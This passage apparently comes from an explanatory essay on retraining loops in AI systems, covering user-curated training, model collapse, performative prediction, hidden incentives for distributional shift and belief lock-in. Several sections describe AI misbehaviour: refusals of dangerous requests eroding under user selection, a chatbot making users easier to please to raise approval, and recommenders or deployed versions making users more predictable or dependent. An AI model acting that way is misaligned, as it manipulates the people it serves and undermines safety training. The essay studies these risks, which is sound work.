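The share settles at about 69% with the fixed source. If all the data is kept, it keeps rising, but slowly, and would reach only about 66% after 1,000 rounds.

A 55% majority can therefore end up with nearly all the replies. If the other 45% of users always prefer B, the chance that a random user gets a reply in their preferred style rises only from 50% to about 55% over the 30 rounds. Users who prefer B also get fewer chances to choose it, because the share of pairs with at least one B reply falls from 75% to 8.5%. If tastes then reversed and B began to win 55% of mixed pairs, B would need about another 30 rounds to get back to half of the replies.

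The calculation ignores that real replies differ in many ways at once, that a policy can learn to use each style with the people who like it, and that developers step in when they notice a problem. It also has no preference model, which matters for most of the loops described earlier. A preference model trained on these choices would learn that A wins 55% of mixed pairs, whatever A's current share. If that model is accurate and the developer restarts from the original policy each round, training with a KL penalty of strength β, A's share will be 55% with β at 1 and 88% with β at 0.1, in round 30 as in round 1. The drift builds up only when each policy starts from the previous one or imitates its output. Avoiding that drift is another reason to restart, besides the overoptimisation that Wolf and colleagues saw in policies carried over between rounds.

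### Selection acts as a hidden reward

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public training dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on such picks. It assumes that users choose among K options according to the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options. With K = 2 and two styles, its equation reduces to the one above.

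The average of e^r, where r is the reward, provably rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. In the two-style example, that variance is proportional to p(1 − p), so the drift is fastest when the styles are evenly split. The process ends when every output has the highest reward that the first model could reach. This can happen even if nobody writes down a reward or trains a preference model.

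When K, the number of options per choice, is very large, t rounds of copying users' picks have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to β = 0.1. More options also speed up the drift. With very large K, style A would pass 95% in 15 rounds instead of 29.

To illustrate the proofs, Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator ten times on its own pictures. In each round it produced 50,000 small images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When this user preferred aeroplanes, the generator ended up drawing almost nothing else. In a second test, the user preferred images that a classifier could label confidently, whatever they showed. Some kinds of object still crowded out others, because the classifier was more confident about them. A team that rewards only "clear" replies could similarly lose whole topics that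 are harder to write about clearly.

Mixing in real images, which made up two thirds of the data, kept the proportions roughly even, while the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from its reference data, but the proof requires more than half the data to come from the reference when each choice has two options, and more than three quarters when it has four. The 10% in the table is far below both thresholds, and the share settles well away from where it began. Real data protects less well when some users pick maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of it failed to protect an image model.

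Selection can also produce real improvement. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains: Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), Rovers (directing robots on Mars) and Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze). A program stood in for users and kept only correct solutions. If several versions of the model had solved the same puzzle, it kept the shortest one. The researchers trained the next version on these solutions and repeated the process five times.

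The number of solved puzzles rose by 196% in Blocksworld, 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban, with most of the gain in the first three rounds. In Blocksworld, the model trained on selected attempts went from 52 solved puzzles to 154, using 356 training examples. A version trained on all its attempts, right or wrong, reached only 79 with 4,017 examples. Later versions also found longer solutions. The starting model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth version found many with up to 35.

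The tests used the same puzzles as the training, so memory may account for part of the improvement. But it can't be simple recall, because the 356 examples each solved a different puzzle and the final model solved only 154. The longer plans also show where the assumption of exact copying is too pessimistic. It rules out any new output, but a neural network that learns from short solutions may become able to find longer ones.

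Corrêa and colleagues prove that this kind of training is a special case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE weights each attempt by its reward, as Cursor does when training Tab. If kept attempts have a reward of 1 and discarded ones a reward of 0, the discarded ones have no effect on training, and the model just learns to imitate the kept ones. The result still holds, with suitable weights, if some kept attempts come from older versions of the model.

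The proof is the basis for a safety warning. In the puzzles, the researchers chose correctness as the hidden reward. With a public chatbot, the reward is whatever leads people to keep or share a reply, and it may conflict with the model's safety training. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and users keep 20% of the refusals but 80% of the harmful answers. If each new policy copies the replies users kept, the refusal rate falls to 69% after one round, 36% after two and 12% after three, even though the developer never decided to reward harmful answers. Corrêa and colleagues tested only puzzles, but the objections to proper refusals in WildChat suggest that the conflict is realistic.

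### Losing what is rare

A loop can lose variety even when users have no preference. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) report in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects. One cause, according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), is that generated data tends to leave out rare parts of the original data. If 1% of a chatbot's replies explain things with a diagram, a random sample of 200 replies has a 13% chance of containing none. A policy that copies such a sample exactly will never draw a diagram, and neither will later policies trained the same way on its output.

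Chance alone causes drift slowly when samples are large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that, in simple models, the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. For a bell curve re-estimated from n samples each round, the spread shrinks to zero in roughly n rounds. If a company trains on 100,000 replies a month, the risk of losing common kinds of reply this way would be small. Rare kinds are at much greater risk, and selection by users can remove them far sooner than chance would.

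The main reply to the warning about collapse is that developers can keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirms that models tend towards collapse when each generation's output replaces the original data, but finds that they avoid it when the output is added to the original data. This held for several kinds and sizes of model.

Suppose each model learns only one number, the average length of a reply, from a batch of examples, and its estimate has a typical error of one word. If each new batch replaces the last, every estimate includes the previous error and adds a new one, so after 100 batches the typical error is ten words. If the developer keeps all the batches, the hundredth makes up only a hundredth of the data and barely changes the average. The typical error after 100 batches is then about 1.3 words.

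*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when training avoids collapse, accumulating too much generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Keeping old data also doesn't remove a consistent preference. Random errors partly cancel out from batch to batch, but a preference for style A pushes every batch the same way. In the table, keeping everything limits A to 58% after 30 rounds, rather than 96%, but it would slow the response to a genuine change in taste just as much. This calculation applies only indirectly to the loops from 2022 and 2023, because their pooled data trained a preference model instead of the policy.

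Deployment data is also less artificial than the data in most collapse experiments, because users write their half of each conversation. Each round therefore brings the developer new human requests, but no new human answers for the policy to imitate. The requests may also depend on what the last policy was good at.

### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next model learns from defaults that the first one helped to cause. A preference model similarly affects its later training data, because the policy trained on its scores determines which replies users see and choose between.

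They write D(θ) for the data that results from releasing a model with parameters θ. Retraining means finding the parameters with the lowest loss on D(θ), releasing that model and starting again. It converges if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the parameters, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. β (unrelated to the KL penalty) measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

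If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic app might learn only from the day before. When it predicts a clear bridge, drivers fill the bridge, and when it predicts a jam, they stay away. The app will be wrong every day, and each retraining will reverse the mistake.

If retraining converges, it reaches what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it produces. It may not be the best model overall. In the two-style example, a policy that writes only B is stable because users who see two B replies can only pick B, even though they would choose A 55% of the time if they saw one reply in each style.

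Perdomo and colleagues make the same point with a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% makes the true chance 74%. A retrained model forecasts 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the true chance. But a forecast of 83% would have a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188). Although it overstates the chance of heads, which would then be about 77%, it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

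So the model with the lowest loss may not be what a developer wants either, since it gets part of its accuracy by influencing the outcomes it is meant to predict. A chatbot scored on approval could similarly raise its score by making users easier to please.

The stable model and the lowest-loss model are close together when the data responds only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most proportional to ε/γ. With a stronger response, they can be as far apart as possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

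Researchers have extended the convergence results beyond the simple losses in the original proof. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) measures the shift in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits neural networks better. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a broad class of algorithms that learn continually. But none of the companies discussed here has published an estimate of how much a new model changes its users' data, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition holds.

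The original framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data no matter when a company releases it, which rules out lasting changes in the users. If a year with a flattering chatbot has taught people to expect praise, a company that returns to its old model will get different data than it did before.

### Training that rewards changing the users

A system that recommends news can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its readers or by making them more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask which kinds of training lead a system to make its users more predictable. Ordinary training often doesn't, because each update depends only on the immediate result, not on how the output affects users later. They call the incentive hidden when changing the users would improve the system's performance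 but training doesn't lead the system to do so.

A simple game tests whether an agent trained only on immediate rewards will change its environment to increase later ones. In each round the agent can cooperate, which lowers its immediate reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. Cooperation represents an investment in changing the environment. An agent trained only on immediate rewards should never make that investment, so cooperating counts as failing the test.

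Agents with basic training passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents trained this way often failed, even though the reward had not changed. An agent that happened to cooperate made its own next round easier, so it scored well and the procedure copied it.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service in which seeing an article increases a reader's interest in that topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. Both assumptions guarantee some drift. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

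They tried moving agents between copies of the environment, so that when an agent invests in one copy, a different agent gets the benefit. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news service, and they concluded that such systems need a different remedy.

The study predates modern chatbots, but the retraining loops described earlier have a similar two-level structure. Meta's reinforcement learning scores only the next reply, so it does little to reward changing a user over time, but the week-long A/B test then selects between whole versions. A version that makes its users more dependent during that week will have an advantage, even if no training step rewarded dependence. Choosing between two versions every month or so is much weaker selection than copying agents every few steps, so this is a risk to test for rather than a demonstrated effect. Moving users between versions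 during the week would weaken the advantage, but it would also make real improvements that take several days to appear harder to measure.

### Could a whole population settle on a mistake?

Chatbots might also narrow what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, and the users take this as independent confirmation. The next model then learns from users who have become more confident without seeing new evidence.

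In their mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's estimates. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and people give the AI's a weight of λ₂. The group never settles on the true value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product of the three numbers is 0.81, and the group eventually finds the right answer. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21. Confidence then grows faster through repetition than through new measurements, and the early errors become permanent.

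The weights probably shrink as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so this threshold is harder to reach than it looks for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. If the AI gives each of the N − 1 people a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the error. A group that settles on 10.01 when the truth is 10 counts as locked in to a false belief.

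Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano and had them consult an "authority", played by the same model, that could see all their opinions. On each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, initially varied opinions gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In the debate about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and never gave them new evidence that could correct their opinions.

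The evidence from real users comes from WildChat. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion, and looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of GPT. On their main measure, variety began to fall faster, or to grow more slowly, after all three switches they could test. Over the year, though, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

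A sudden change when users switch to a new model version is better evidence than a gradual decline, since most other influences on users change smoothly. It still can't establish the loop, because the new version differs from the old one in many ways. People may ask it a narrower range of questions because it is better at some tasks or refuses others. Their questions to a chatbot can also become less varied without their beliefs doing so. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

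They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, which would be much more informative. A company could train two versions of its chatbot that differ only in whether their training data includes recent user conversations, randomly assign users to one version for several months, and then ask both groups for their opinions outside the chatbot.
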